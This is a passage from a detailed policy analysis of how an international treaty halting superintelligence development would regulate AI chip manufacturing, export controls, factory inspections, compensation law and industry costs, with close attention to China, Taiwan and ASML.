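Existing controls already restrict sales of ASML's best machines roughly as the treaty would restrict sales to non-members. The United States persuaded the Netherlands to block an EUV sale to China in 2019, and no EUV machine has entered China since. Feith considers this the clearest success of export controls. The Dutch government also requires licences for ASML's more advanced immersion machines, but AI Frontiers notes that Dutch and Japanese companies can still sell older ones to Chinese factories.

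American rules are broader on paper. Since December 2024, the US has claimed authority over certain chipmaking tools made abroad if they contain even one chip produced with American technology, a condition that practically every supplier outside China meets. But the rules exempt companies based in the Netherlands, Japan and other countries with similar controls. Japan also lobbied hard to keep CXMT off the strictest American blacklist, because Tokyo Electron earned 45 percent of its revenue in China. The US instead put CXMT on a narrower list that only stops the US Department of War from doing business with it.

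By December 2026, negotiators had agreed to put the Match Act in the defence bill. The Act would press allies to adopt the American restrictions. If they refused, Washington could use its authority over foreign tools that depend on American technology. ASML has a lot to lose. China accounts for about 20 percent of its 2026 sales, down from 33 percent in 2025, according to Slashdot's summary. ASML's finance chief said the Act would push China to build its own tools, according to the Vanguard USA's *Langdao Silex claims a 15W EUV source, far below ASML's*.

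Feith replies that China has pursued self-reliance in many industries that nobody restricted, such as solar panels and high-speed rail, so cheaper access to foreign tools would speed up that effort. Both men could be right, since restrictions may slow China's factories while giving its toolmakers their first serious customers. A treaty would have to bind those toolmakers too. Soha's *Trung Quốc công bố "Trái tim" của máy quang khắc EUV*, a Vietnamese report, cites the research firm Bernstein's estimate that domestic suppliers' share of China's market for wafer-making equipment is 28 percent in 2026 and could reach 52 percent by 2028.

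### The same machines print phone chips

The drafts let members trade freely in equipment for making non-AI chips. But a scanner prints whatever pattern its mask contains, so the same machine can make phone processors one week and AI chips the next. According to CNAS, AI companies expanded their supply in earlier years by outbidding phone makers for slots on the same production lines.

Both drafts define AI equipment by its use. If TSMC ordered a scanner for a phone-chip production line, ASML could deliver it without the council's consent. The machine would become AI equipment only when TSMC ran Nvidia's wafers through it. The notes to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies point out that phone chips and AI chips are "easily differentiated". That helps inspectors of finished chips, but not an official who has to classify a scanner before it ships.

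While the treaty held, monitors would cover any factory that could produce AI chips, so they would notice if a phone-chip line switched to making them. The greater danger is that a country could spend ten years building a large phone-chip industry without any approvals, then withdraw from the treaty and convert the factories. Scher and colleagues wrote the strict rule on equipment to prevent this kind of build-up.

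Memory has the same problem. AI now accounts for most of the demand for HBM, but an HBM stack consists of ordinary memory dies, thinned and joined by tiny vertical wires called through-silicon vias, so a factory that makes memory for laptops already has most of the equipment. The steps specific to HBM come later in production, when the manufacturer drills the vias and bonds the layers together.

The unwritten annex could define AI equipment broadly or narrowly. A broad definition would include every EUV scanner and every advanced immersion machine, whoever ordered it. That would close the gap, but the United States and China would each gain a veto over new factories for phones, laptops and some cars. Samsung, for example, would need Chinese consent to expand production of phone memory.

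A narrow definition would cover only the machines used almost exclusively for AI chips, such as those for stacking HBM and for CoWoS-style packaging, and would leave the rest of the industry alone. The list would need updating, since American controls still omit the equipment for hybrid bonding, a way of joining memory layers that future HBM will probably need. A narrow rule would also restrict only the parts of the supply chain that are quickest to expand. TSMC has greatly increased its packaging capacity since 2023, while a new wafer factory takes years to build. A country with many phone-chip factories would already have the part that takes longest to build.

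A more practical rule would let members replace old scanners freely but require approval for machines that add capacity. Toolmakers would then have to certify that each old machine had been scrapped, as data centres would have to do for old chips.

### What China already makes

China would help run the treaty under the November text, so monitors would be in its declared factories as well as TSMC's. But China could also make chips in undeclared factories. The size of that risk depends on how much of the chipmaking it can do without foreign suppliers.

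James (2026), in *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices*, calls SMIC China's only foundry in the seven-nanometre class. SMIC ran at 93.7 percent of capacity in the second quarter of 2026. It has 5.4 percent of the world foundry market by revenue, third behind TSMC and Samsung, according to TrendForce figures in Yeni Akit's Turkish report *SMIC, fason çip üretiminde TSMC ve Samsung’un ardından üçüncü sırada*. Most of that revenue comes from older kinds of chip. Its two best processes are a seven-nanometre-class process, which Huawei uses for its Ascend AI chips, and a newer five-nanometre-class process.

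SMIC makes all of these with DUV machines. The wavelength of their light is too long to print the finest patterns in one exposure, so SMIC divides a layer into several patterns and prints them one after another. This technique, called multipatterning, adds many steps, and each can introduce defects. HotHardware's *China's New DUV Lithography Machines Mark A Major Shift* describes it as far more expensive and less efficient than EUV. The machines are also foreign. CSIS's *Breakthroughs or Boasts?* attributes China's seven-nanometre chips to ASML equipment stockpiled before the controls took effect.

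Chinese demand far exceeds SMIC's capacity. *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, 2026) lists fifteen AI chip designers competing for it. *华为43%，寒武11%*, an article from the Chinese business outlet TMTPost, puts Huawei's share of SMIC's advanced capacity in 2026 at 43 percent and that of Cambricon, another designer, at 11 percent. SMIC's co-chief executive, Zhao Haijun, expects the industry's shortage to last until at least mid-2028, according to *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles* in Global Times, a Chinese state media outlet.

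Estimates of the resulting output vary widely. Feith cites the Institute for Progress, which expects Huawei to make between 62,000 and 160,000 B300-equivalents in 2026, or 1 to 2 percent of American companies' output. If a B300 counts as two and a half H100s, that is 155,000 to 400,000 H100-equivalents. But the Townhall column against the Chip Security Act put Huawei's shipments in China at 572,000 AI chips in the first half of 2026. If Huawei kept up that rate for a year, the total would stay within the Institute's range only if its average chip were at most about 35 percent as fast as an H100.

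Some of those shipments may have come from stock, including the dies that TSMC unknowingly made for Huawei, and many could be slower models. Feith says even Huawei's recent Ascend 950PR is behind the H100. Still, the gap between the two figures is large, and both concern a well-known company selling chips openly. According to Inc. Russia, the Chinese AI company DeepSeek plans to put at least 160,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950DT chips in one data centre in Inner Mongolia. Huawei has raised that chip's price by 60 percent, citing a shortage of components.

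Memory may be the tighter limit. CXMT makes second-generation HBM, comparable to what South Korean companies first produced in 2016. It is reportedly working on a third generation, which would leave it three to four years behind them. AI Frontiers guesses that Chinese companies could make about seven million HBM dies in 2026, enough for about 600,000 AI chips similar to the H100. The calculation assumes eight stacks per chip and a 70 percent packaging yield, so it works only if each "die" is a whole stack. If the seven million were single layers, with eight to a stack, they would supply only about 77,000 chips.

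Huawei has relied mainly on foreign memory that it bought earlier. Chinese companies reportedly acquired 13 million Samsung HBM stacks before American controls took effect in December 2024, including seven million in the final month. AI Frontiers estimates that this is enough for about 1.6 million of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips. Later, several Taiwanese companies reportedly attached Samsung HBM loosely to very simple processors so that buyers in China could remove it. SemiAnalysis believes this trade has now stopped.

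These stockpiles would make it harder for monitors to catch the theft of logic dies by counting HBM shipments, because a country with a hidden store of HBM could use stolen dies without ordering new memory. The treaty would therefore have to count loose HBM stacks as well as chips when it began. Neither draft lists loose stacks in the register of clusters.

### How good are Chinese lithography machines?

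China began making its own immersion DUV machines in 2026. Chinese toolmakers planned to ship about five that year and roughly 20 in 2027 to SMIC, CXMT and another foundry, Hua Hong, according to a report in The Information cited by RANE (2026). ASML makes about 130 a year, as James (2026) notes in *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*. Teams from several companies have moved into one state-backed company in Shanghai, which works with Huawei. Some critical parts still come from Japan, and delays at local suppliers have held back production.

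The machines are also well behind ASML's in quality. Tom's Hardware compares the best one to a model that ASML introduced in 2008 for 32-nanometre chips. SMIC might be able to use the best one in a 28-nanometre process by 2027, but chips below ten nanometres would need redesigned scanners and several more years.

It is unclear when China will have these machines in quantity. The AI Futures Project's June forecast put commercial-scale production in the mid-2030s, but TrendForce (2026) relays a July Reuters report that mass production had already begun, so the forecast date may be too late. The answer also depends on what counts as commercial scale, since 20 machines a year would matter a great deal to SMIC but very little to ASML.

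EUV is much further away. China completed a prototype EUV machine in early 2025 that takes up nearly a whole factory floor. TrendForce, citing Reuters, says the machine can generate EUV light but hasn't produced a working chip. Reuters reported in December 2025 that the Chinese government wanted working chips from it by 2028, and that people close to the project considered 2030 more realistic.

A separate start-up, Langdao Silex, showed a prototype EUV light source in October 2026 and claimed an output of more than 15 watts. Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source* reports that the company didn't switch it on at the exhibition. The company also seems to have measured the power where the light is created, whereas ASML measures it after mirrors have collected the light, by which point much of the light has been lost. Langdao Silex expects to need three to five more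 years before it can sell the source, which is only one component of a scanner. ASML's scanners have hundreds of thousands of parts from more than 800 suppliers.

In *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*, Jo (2026) interviewed South Korean experts who doubted that China could build a viable EUV machine within ten years. Ahn Jin-ho, a specialist at Hanyang University, suspects that China's announcements of progress are partly meant to persuade Washington that its restrictions are pointless. Kim Hyung-joon of Seoul National University says state-funded projects are under pressure to show results. Their scepticism is reasonable, though South Korea's chip industry competes with China's.

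### Would replication take more than a decade?

The online supplement to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies says that even technologically advanced countries would probably need over a decade to replicate the supply chain. The evidence supports this for the most advanced chips. China has been without EUV machines since at least 2019 and has spent heavily on trying to replace them, but it still had no working EUV chip seven years later.

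According to Tom's Hardware, ASML's demonstration machines had light sources of about 10 watts in 2007. The sources reached about 40 watts in 2013, and ASML introduced 250-watt ones for commercial production in 2018. If Langdao Silex also took eleven years to go from a weak source to a commercial one, it would finish in about 2037. China could be quicker because it knows that the method works, but it lacks the help ASML had from the world's best suppliers.

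Breaking the treaty wouldn't require the most advanced chips. A thousand H100s, which Nvidia launched in 2022, would be enough for a banned training run. If a Chinese chip were a third as fast, 3,000 of them could do the same work in the same time. China already makes such chips with the ASML equipment it has, so it has done most of the replication it would need. The decade estimate fits countries such as Russia or India much better, because they have no comparable industry and, as non-members, would face a presumption of denial for any AI equipment they tried to buy.

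A secret project could run at a large loss, so experts' doubts about when China's EUV programme could compete commercially apply less to it. The power of the light source mainly determines how many wafers a machine can print in an hour. All else being equal, a machine with a 15-watt source would print about one-seventeenth as many as one with a 250-watt source. That would ruin a commercial foundry but might be enough for a government that wanted a few hundred wafers. The government would still need the mirrors, the wafer stage and a working process, so accepting a weaker light source would shorten the time needed without removing those obstacles.

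The treaty could also slow replication directly, because Article VIII would restrict advances in making AI-relevant chips, and a Chinese EUV machine would almost certainly qualify. China would then have to submit its lithography programme to monitoring or end it, while ASML kept the machines it had already perfected. Beijing has treated self-sufficiency in chips as a national goal for years, so it might find this harder to accept than the limits on AI training. It might ask for guaranteed access to ASML's machines in return. China would also have to stop Huawei's new Ascend generations, which City News Service's *Huawei Accelerates Ascend AI Chip Roadmap as Super-Node Deployments Scale Up* (2026) reports are due in 2027, 2028 and 2029.

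### How small could a secret factory be?

At the yields in the earlier H200 example, one wafer provides about 43 finished chips, so a thousand chips need only 24 wafers. The industry makes millions of advanced wafers a year. Even if only 20 percent of the dies worked, 81 wafers would be enough for a thousand chips.

Printing the wafers wouldn't take many machines either. If each of the 81 wafers needed 80 exposures, there would be 6,480 in total. One of ASML's current immersion scanners can expose more than 250 wafers an hour, so it could do them all in about 26 hours of running time. The wafers would still take months to finish, because each goes through hundreds of steps between exposures.

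A secret factory would therefore need very little capacity, but it would still need at least one of every kind of machine, a clean room, special gases and chemicals, and a team that already knew how to run the process. Buying all of this for a new site would leave traces with dozens of suppliers. It would be much easier to run a few dozen wafers through an already equipped factory or a company's research line, so inspectors should probably worry more about undeclared wafers in known buildings than about unknown buildings. The annex to Article VI should include research and pilot lines, which might otherwise escape monitoring because they don't sell anything.

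This applies as much to the United States as to China. Intel has advanced factories in the United States, TSMC is building more, and two of the four big toolmakers are American. Chinese inspectors would have good reason to ask what Intel's development lines were making.

A new building could be hidden. The Chinese EUV prototype filled nearly an entire factory floor and was finished in early 2025, but the public learned of it only that December, from Reuters. Foreign intelligence agencies may have known sooner. A factory in ordinary use would be harder to hide, because it would need steady deliveries and hundreds of workers.

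Huawei's suppliers are a better test, because they have operated under American sanctions for years. SemiAnalysis describes a state-backed network of factories linked to Huawei that was expanding rapidly and evading export controls. Feith refers to "dozens of fabs reportedly producing restricted chips for Huawei", while James calls SMIC the only Chinese foundry in the seven-nanometre class. Both can be true if most of those factories make less advanced products. Outsiders found the buildings easily enough, but they evidently can't say with confidence what each one makes. An inspector with a right to enter would learn much more than an analyst with satellite pictures and company filings.

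Nuclear inspectors must check declared sites and, as a separate task, look for facilities that a state hasn't declared, according to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023). *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) lists chip factory inspections among its methods, but says that no single method is foolproof. Inspectors can't visit a factory they don't know exists, so the treaty would also need tool records, tips from suppliers and workers, and the right to inspect suspicious buildings at short notice.

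Finished chips could also reveal an unknown factory. Cankaya argues in *TSMC most definitely has a golden record of all AI chips* that TSMC can account for every AI chip it has made. If inspectors found a chip that matched no production records, they would know that someone had made it elsewhere or falsified a record. Experts can often identify the manufacturer by taking a chip apart, as TechInsights did when it found TSMC's die inside a Huawei processor. But inspectors would have to find one of the chips first, and by then a training run might have finished.

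### Dependence on Taiwan

The drafts depend largely on one company making about 90 percent of the most advanced chips, mostly on one island. That makes monitoring easier, but a war, a blockade or a major earthquake could halt most of the world's AI chip production. Governments would then rush to build their own factories, and the treaty would lose the narrow supply chain it relies on at a time when governments had little trust in each other.

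Taiwan would also be exposed to China's veto. TSMC needs a steady supply of new machines from ASML, Applied Materials, Lam Research and Tokyo Electron, and the November text would let Beijing refuse any meant for AI chips. If Taiwan had no side agreement with the treaty body, it would be outside the treaty, and the presumption of denial would apply. Washington could respond by vetoing equipment for SMIC, but that would hurt China much less than a veto on TSMC's equipment would hurt the United States. The book's draft, which leaves such decisions to a risk assessment, would give Beijing less influence over Taiwan's factories.

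The United States is trying to depend less on Taiwan for chips. TSMC is investing $165 billion in Arizona and has sold all the capacity of its fourth plant there before starting construction. CNAS wants the US government to use Pax Silica, an initiative with allied countries, to make supply chains more resilient. Each new location gives inspectors another site to cover and makes it easier for one more country to produce AI chips after leaving the treaty. If the new plants belong to TSMC, Samsung or Intel, inspectors would at least deal with the same few companies.

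## What law would bind the companies, and who would pay?

Both drafts bind only the states that join, so a chip company would have no legal obligations under them until a legislature wrote its government's commitments into law. The best working example is the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since April 1997, because its inspectors enter private factories that make ordinary products. Scher and colleagues cite the US law that implemented it, the *Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998*, as a precedent for restricting private industry in order to comply with a treaty.

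### One chemical plant under the 1998 Act

Suppose an American company makes thiodiglycol, which is used in some inks and dyes but can be turned into mustard gas in one reaction. The Chemical Weapons Convention puts it on Schedule 2, the list of chemicals that could go into weapons but have some legitimate uses.

If the company makes more than a tonne a year, it must file an annual declaration with the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which also runs chip export controls. If it makes more than ten tonnes, the plant is also open to routine inspections by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), the Convention's inspection agency. According to BIS's *Lessons learned from industry inspections*, BIS staff host and escort the inspectors and help the company prepare.

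Before routine inspections begin, the US government and the OPCW normally negotiate a facility agreement, which lists the areas, equipment, computers and records that inspectors may and may not see. The owner can help prepare it. Inspectors then give 48 hours' notice of a visit and can stay for up to four days. The company identifies its confidential business information in advance so its escorts know what to protect.

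The owner can refuse to let the inspectors in, and the government must then ask a judge for a warrant. The judge must issue it promptly once an official swears that the Convention is in force and covers the plant, according to CustomsMobile's *Warrants*, a copy of that part of the US Code. Anyone who wilfully blocks an inspection risks a civil penalty of up to $25,000 for each day the violation continues, according to the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site. Someone who makes a chemical weapon faces prison for any term of years, and can also lose property and the right to export.

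The Act gives unusually generous protection to companies whose secrets leak. A company can sue the US government for what an international inspector did, as if an American official had done it. It must first give a year's notice, during which the State Department seeks redress through diplomacy. If the company then produces basic evidence that an inspector took or revealed its information, the government must disprove the claim. The court can consider whether the same technology appeared elsewhere a reasonable time after the inspection.

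Chemical inspections have become routine. By the end of August 2025, the OPCW had made 4,891 industry inspections in more than 80 countries, or about 170 a year, according to its *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use of Chemical Weapons* (2025), a background paper for a United Nations conference. The United States had its first in May 2000 and has since had at least a hundred. BIS (2008) stated that companies had reported no loss of confidential information. BIS runs the programme, so it has an interest in saying so, and a company may not know that someone has copied its secrets. But the law requires a yearly report to Congress on any company that claims to have lost trade secrets, which makes a large leak harder to hide.

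### The same steps in a chip factory

An annual declaration would be much too slow for a chip factory, since a thousand stolen H100s could finish a banned training run in under twelve days. Four-day visits would also be too short to follow wafers that take months to finish. Article VI would therefore need resident inspectors. Scher and colleagues note that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps two at every American nuclear power plant, and that meat producers can't slaughter animals unless a government inspector is on site. But these inspectors all work for the country where the plant is, while those at a TSMC plant might come from China.

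The American record on secrets is weaker evidence than it looks. The first hundred chemical inspections lasted at most four days each, or 400 days in total. A resident team at one chip factory would pass that total in just over thirteen months.

TSMC's main secrets are its yields and its process recipes, which specify the exact gases, temperatures and timings of hundreds of steps. SK Hynix's include how it thins and bonds the layers of a memory stack. Inspectors who only count wafers and chips don't need the recipes, and a facility agreement like the chemical industry's could put the computers that hold them off limits. Yields are harder to keep secret, because inspectors need them for the material balance. A foundry could reveal its yields only to a few cleared inspectors, or let a neutral auditor calculate the balance and report whether the figures match.

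Production counts are also sensitive. Anyone who knows how many Nvidia wafers TSMC started this month can estimate Nvidia's sales a few months ahead, which would be valuable to a competitor or an investor. The law would have to make it a crime for inspectors and the officials who read their reports to trade on that knowledge.

The draft from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* requires the agency to protect commercial and industrial secrets, and challenge inspectors may pass to its council only what bears on the treaty. The November text also restricts challenge inspectors in this way, but its technical body must give the United States and China everything it receives or generates, unfiltered. If TSMC gave its yields to the technical body, the Chinese government would have a right to them, and SMIC, a Chinese state-backed company, is trying to catch up with TSMC.

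Memory makers have reason to worry about trade secret theft. In 2020 the Taiwanese foundry UMC pleaded guilty in an American court to stealing Micron's trade secrets, in a case about UMC's joint project with the Chinese memory maker Fujian Jinhua. A judge acquitted Fujian Jinhua in 2024.

Copying the 1998 Act's remedies would probably leave American taxpayers paying for a Chinese inspector's leak. If an inspector's leak costs the US Treasury money, the Act punishes the people responsible and any foreign government that knowingly helped them. That government loses access to controlled American exports for at least five years, and its airlines lose their landing rights. The president can waive these penalties for national security. If a Chinese inspector passed Micron's secrets to CXMT, a similar law would require sanctions on China, the only other member of the treaty's council, and the president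 would probably waive them. Micron could still sue the US government for its losses.

The $25,000 daily fine would be negligible for these companies, since Nvidia takes in that much about every four seconds. Article VI would require a factory that keeps monitors out to stop making AI chips, which is a far stronger penalty.

Two other features of the Act would have to be removed. The first lets the president refuse any inspection that might threaten national security. The United States and China would both be tempted to use such a power for the sites that the other most wanted to see. The second requires the government to get a criminal search warrant, based on probable cause, if the owner of a suspected site refuses a challenge inspection. The drafts allow only 24 hours for access. A judge can act that quickly, but the evidence might be foreign intelligence that nobody wants to show in court.

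According to the OPCW, no country has ever requested a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention. If one did, the inspection would go ahead unless three-quarters of the OPCW's executive council voted against it. The November text instead requires both members of its council, the United States and China, to agree to a challenge inspection, so each could block any inspection of its own factories.

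### Which countries would need new laws?

A company is subject to the law of each country where it operates. TSMC would follow American law in Arizona, and SK Hynix would follow Chinese law at its memory factory in Wuxi. Besides Taiwan's government, five others control most of the supply chain, and all of them would need legislation.

| Country | Main companies | Law it could build on | What would be missing or in the way |
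|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Nvidia, AMD, Micron, Intel, Applied Materials | Export controls on chips and tools | Controls on sales inside the country; a right of entry for foreign inspectors |
| Netherlands | ASML | Export licences for lithography machines | The European Union shares control of trade rules, so other members would have a say |
| South Korea | SK Hynix, Samsung | Approval for exports of "national core technology", including advanced memory processes | An exception that lets inspectors see that technology |
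| Japan | Tokyo Electron, Advantest | Export licences under its foreign trade law | Controls on sales inside the country |
| China | Huawei, SMIC, CXMT | Its 2020 export control law | An exception to its ban on giving data to foreign law enforcement without approval |

The American experience suggests that this would take years. Congress passed the chemical law eighteen months after the Convention took effect, and the first industry inspection came three years after the Convention took effect. Since Article VI gives factories no grace period, governments would have to pass the laws before the treaty took effect or accept a long halt in production.

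Some countries may never finish passing the laws a treaty requires. By the OPCW's count, 14 of the 24 countries invited to a conference on a Middle East zone free of weapons of mass destruction had comprehensive laws to carry out the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2025, 28 years after it took effect. Five had partial laws and five had none, including two that had not joined the Convention. This matters for AI chips because several Gulf countries are building large data centres. A country could join the superintelligence treaty and still have no legal power to punish a company that hid a server.

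The wording of the law would matter too. In *Bond v. United States* (2014), prosecutors had charged a woman under the 1998 Act, which bans nearly any toxic chemical without a peaceful purpose, for spreading irritant chemicals on her rival's door handle and letterbox. The Supreme Court held that the Convention itself binds only states, and that Congress had not clearly meant the Act to cover such a local crime. A chip law with a definition as broad as the drafts' "AI chips" would invite similar arguments over graphics cards.

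A law also does little if the government enforcing it wants to cheat. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 and declared more than 1,300 tons of chemicals for destruction, but the OPCW could never confirm that the declaration was complete. It later concluded that Syrian officials had repeatedly tried to mislead it. A Chinese law could stop Huawei from hiding chips from Beijing, but only foreign inspectors and intelligence agencies could check whether Beijing was hiding them.

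### Taiwan's legal position

Taiwan ratified the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1970. The following year the People's Republic took over China's seat at the United Nations, and most countries stopped treating Taiwan as a state that could belong to such treaties. Inspections continued anyway, under a 1971 agreement among Taiwan, the United States and the IAEA. Scher and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for AI chips, which could include a declaration that Taiwan accepts both routine and challenge inspections.

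The nuclear arrangement worked partly because Taiwan depended on the United States. In 1988 a senior Taiwanese nuclear scientist defected to the United States with evidence of secret weapons work, and the United States pressured Taiwan into closing the research reactor involved. The United States still has that influence because Taiwan relies on it for arms. But the United States now relies on Taiwan for most of its advanced chips, so a threat to cut trade would be much less believable.

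Taiwan's chemical companies already operate without such an arrangement. Taiwan is outside the Chemical Weapons Convention, whose members may not sell Schedule 2 chemicals to non-members. The equivalent for chips would be a presumption of denial for export licences on every new machine for TSMC's AI production.

The greatest difficulty is China's role. The November text would give Beijing a say over inspections in Taiwan and automatic access to the results, neither of which it has under the nuclear agreement. A TSMC engineer who handed process data to a Chinese inspector could also be committing a crime, because Taiwan's National Security Act, as amended in 2022, sets prison terms of up to twelve years for passing core technologies to China. Prosecutors used this law in August 2025 to charge three people over TSMC's two-nanometre secrets, although the alleged recipient was a Japanese supplier.

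Taiwan could change its law for inspectors, but its parliament would have to vote to give TSMC's data to China, which claims the island. A more acceptable version would let American and neutral inspectors into TSMC's plants and send Beijing only totals and a signed statement that they balance. This would need an exception to the rule against filtering. China might ask for the same treatment at SMIC, and then the United States would learn less about the factories it most distrusts.

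### What the rules would cost

Inspections themselves would be cheap. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission charges the owner of each American power reactor roughly $5 million a year. A fee ten times as large for a TSMC plant would be 0.04 percent of the company's 2025 revenue. Companies would not have to fund the treaty body under either draft. The United States and China would fund it under the November text, while the book's draft divides the cost among all members on a scale based on the United Nations budget. Companies would still pay for their own record-keeping, security and escorts. Even under Britain's chemical law, which covers far fewer sensitive sites, the national authority collects information from about 350 organisations a year, according to UKNA's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act*.

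Delays would cost more. Nvidia's data-centre sales were about $194 billion in its financial year to January 2026, or $530 million a day. If the 14-day notice before each delivery held up finished goods, about $7.4 billion worth would be waiting at any time. At 5 percent interest, holding them would cost around $370 million a year, or 0.2 percent of revenue. Companies that filed their notices while chips were still in production would avoid most of this cost. A 120-day halt while factories waited for monitors would delay or prevent about $64 billion of Nvidia's sales.

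The largest cost would be lost sales, and some companies would lose more than others. The table uses the companies' published figures to show what would happen if sales of AI chips and their parts fell by three-quarters at unchanged prices. That is roughly the cut in 2026 output that would keep the world's stock of chips from growing.

| Company | Revenue | Share from AI chips or their parts | Share of revenue lost |
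|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia, year to January 2026 | $216 billion | About 90%, counting all data-centre products | About 67% |
| SK Hynix, 2025 | 97 trillion won (about $68 billion) | About 30%, based on HBM sales in late 2024 | About 22% |
| TSMC, 2025 | $122 billion | A little under 20% | About 14% |
| Micron, year to August 2025 | $37 billion | About 17%, based on HBM sales in the last quarter | About 13% |

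All these companies have grown since, and the memory makers' shares may have shifted because prices for ordinary memory rose sharply. Samsung is harder to assess because it doesn't regularly publish its HBM revenue. It depends much less on AI than SK Hynix does, because it also sells phones, televisions and ordinary memory.

The losses would be smaller in practice for everyone except Nvidia. TSMC could sell some of the freed capacity to phone makers, and Micron and SK Hynix could return to ordinary memory, which is scarce. Nvidia could sell more gaming cards, but its gaming business is a small fraction of the size of its data-centre business. A cap would push up the price of each chip, but to keep its data-centre revenue unchanged on less than a quarter of the output, Nvidia would have to charge more than four times as much. Some customers might pay that during a shortage, but probably not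 if the treaty had also banned the training runs they wanted the chips for.

Shareholders would lose more than the table suggests, because Nvidia's share price depends on years of expected growth. Scher and colleagues accept that their proposed agreement would impose costs on industry and financial markets.

### When would the United States have to pay?

The Fifth Amendment's Takings Clause bars the government from taking private property for public use without "just compensation". Scher and colleagues note that the United States could take chips and gather them into monitored sites, as long as it paid the owners. Much of the cost of a ban therefore depends on which measures a court would consider takings.

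If the government took the chips, it would clearly have to pay for them. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court ruled that the government had taken property when it made raisin growers hand over part of their crop, 47 percent in one year, to keep prices up. The Court also ruled that goods have the same protection as land. Epoch AI counts 20.2 million AI chips worldwide. Buying them all at the 2025 price of an H100 would cost about $630 billion, though many are cheaper models and the United States would pay only for those on its territory.

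The drafts avoid most of that cost by leaving large data centres in private hands. Owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips to a monitored site and use them remotely, which is closer to seizure. Scher and colleagues would let governments buy these chips, or offer benefits such as cheap electricity to owners who move them voluntarily. Governments would also buy broken chips at a reduced price so that nobody repairs them. If small clusters held one percent of the world's chips, buying that one percent would cost about $6 billion.

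A limit on future sales is different. The *Horne* opinion itself noted that a limit on how many raisins growers could sell might have cost them just as much, but that the Constitution treats regulation and seizure differently. Several older cases support the government:

- In *United States v. Central Eureka Mining Co.* (1958), the Court refused compensation to gold mines that the government had closed during the Second World War to free workers and equipment. The government had not taken possession of the mines. An order to stop making AI chips would look very similar.
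- In *Andrus v. Allard* (1979), traders could no longer sell eagle feathers that they had bought legally before a ban. The Court found no taking, partly because they could still keep the feathers, and said that lost future profits were weak grounds for a claim. This would apply to chips in Nvidia's warehouse.
- In *Omnia Commercial Co. v. United States* (1923), the government requisitioned a steelmaker's output during the First World War, and a customer lost a valuable contract to buy some of it. The Court held that the government owed the customer nothing. AI companies with unfilled chip orders would be in the same position.

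Companies would have better arguments under the general test from *Penn Central Transportation Co. v. New York City* (1978). Courts consider how much a rule costs the owner, how far it upsets the expectations behind the owner's investment, and what kind of government action it is. The second factor could help TSMC and Micron, because the US government awarded them billions of dollars under the 2022 CHIPS Act to build factories in America. If it then banned those factories from making the chips they were designed for, a court might find that it was destroying an investment it had encouraged. But the factories could still make other chips, which weakens the claim, and a safety purpose would weigh heavily in the government's favor.

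Disabling chips permanently is harder to classify. In *Miller v. Schoene* (1928), the Supreme Court held that Virginia did not have to pay owners for cedar trees it had ordered them to cut down because the trees carried a disease deadly to nearby apple orchards. A government could argue that AI chips pose a similar danger. Owners would answer that a chip harms nobody until someone misuses it, and that the treaty itself allows monitored chips to keep running.

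Inspections could also lead to claims for compensation. In *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), the Court ruled that California had taken property by giving union organisers a right to enter farms, even though access was limited to three hours a day on 120 days a year. It made exceptions for health and safety inspections, and for access that a company accepts in return for a permit. Congress could use the second exception by making inspections a condition of a licence to make AI chips. The Court also held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984) that trade secrets can be property, and that the government may have to pay if it discloses them after promising confidentiality.

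The Takings Clause binds only American governments, so it would help TSMC in Arizona but not in Taiwan. Other countries have their own rules. In 2016, Germany's Constitutional Court upheld the country's nuclear phase-out but found that power companies deserved compensation for some investments the law had made worthless. In 2021, the government agreed to pay four of them about €2.4 billion, far less than the lost value of their reactors.

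A legislature can also pay compensation that no court would require. In 2004 Congress ended tobacco quotas and gave farmers and quota owners about $10 billion over ten years, which it raised from cigarette companies. Similarly, if a chip law imposed a cap that made the remaining chips much more expensive, a levy on each sale could compensate the workers and companies that lost most.

### Would any chip company support it?

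The main American chemical trade association helped negotiate the Chemical Weapons Convention and lobbied the Senate to ratify it, warning that staying outside could cost companies as much as $600 million a year in exports. But none of its members relied on chemical weapons for their income, so the ban itself cost them nothing. A superintelligence ban would restrict a product that brings in nine-tenths of Nvidia's revenue, and the chip industry has already fought the much milder location checks in the Chip Security Act.

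A uniform rule would still have some advantages for chip companies over today's export controls. Nvidia complains that export limits hand customers to Huawei, and a treaty would put Huawei under the same limits. A treaty could also reopen the Chinese market, which provided about 13 percent of Nvidia's revenue in its 2025 financial year. A freeze on better chip designs would protect whichever company was ahead when it started, which would suit Nvidia more than newer companies such as Cerebras. A company that privately worried about superintelligence could slow down without losing orders to a rival that didn't.

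A limit on chip production would have to come from governments, because competitors who agree to limit output are forming a cartel, which is a crime under American antitrust law. Companies could use this as an excuse to do nothing, but it is also a real obstacle to a voluntary limit.

A common rule affects competitors equally only if they are in the same business. It would leave Nvidia's position relative to AMD and Huawei roughly intact, but it would shrink all three compared with companies that sell phone chips or ordinary memory. Intel, which sells few AI chips, might gain. Investors who can move their money elsewhere would have little reason to care that every AI chip company had suffered equally.

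Political support would therefore have to come from outside the industry. Scher and colleagues write that as of mid-2025, neither the American nor the Chinese government was worried enough about superintelligence to agree to a halt. They expect this to change if leaders come to understand the danger, and they suggest starting with smaller steps. In the first stage, the two governments would declare shared principles, begin tracking AI hardware and exchange limited information about it. They would negotiate the monitoring of chip factories in the third stage and begin it in the fourth. Chip companies could be legally required to report their sales years before they had to admit foreign inspectors.
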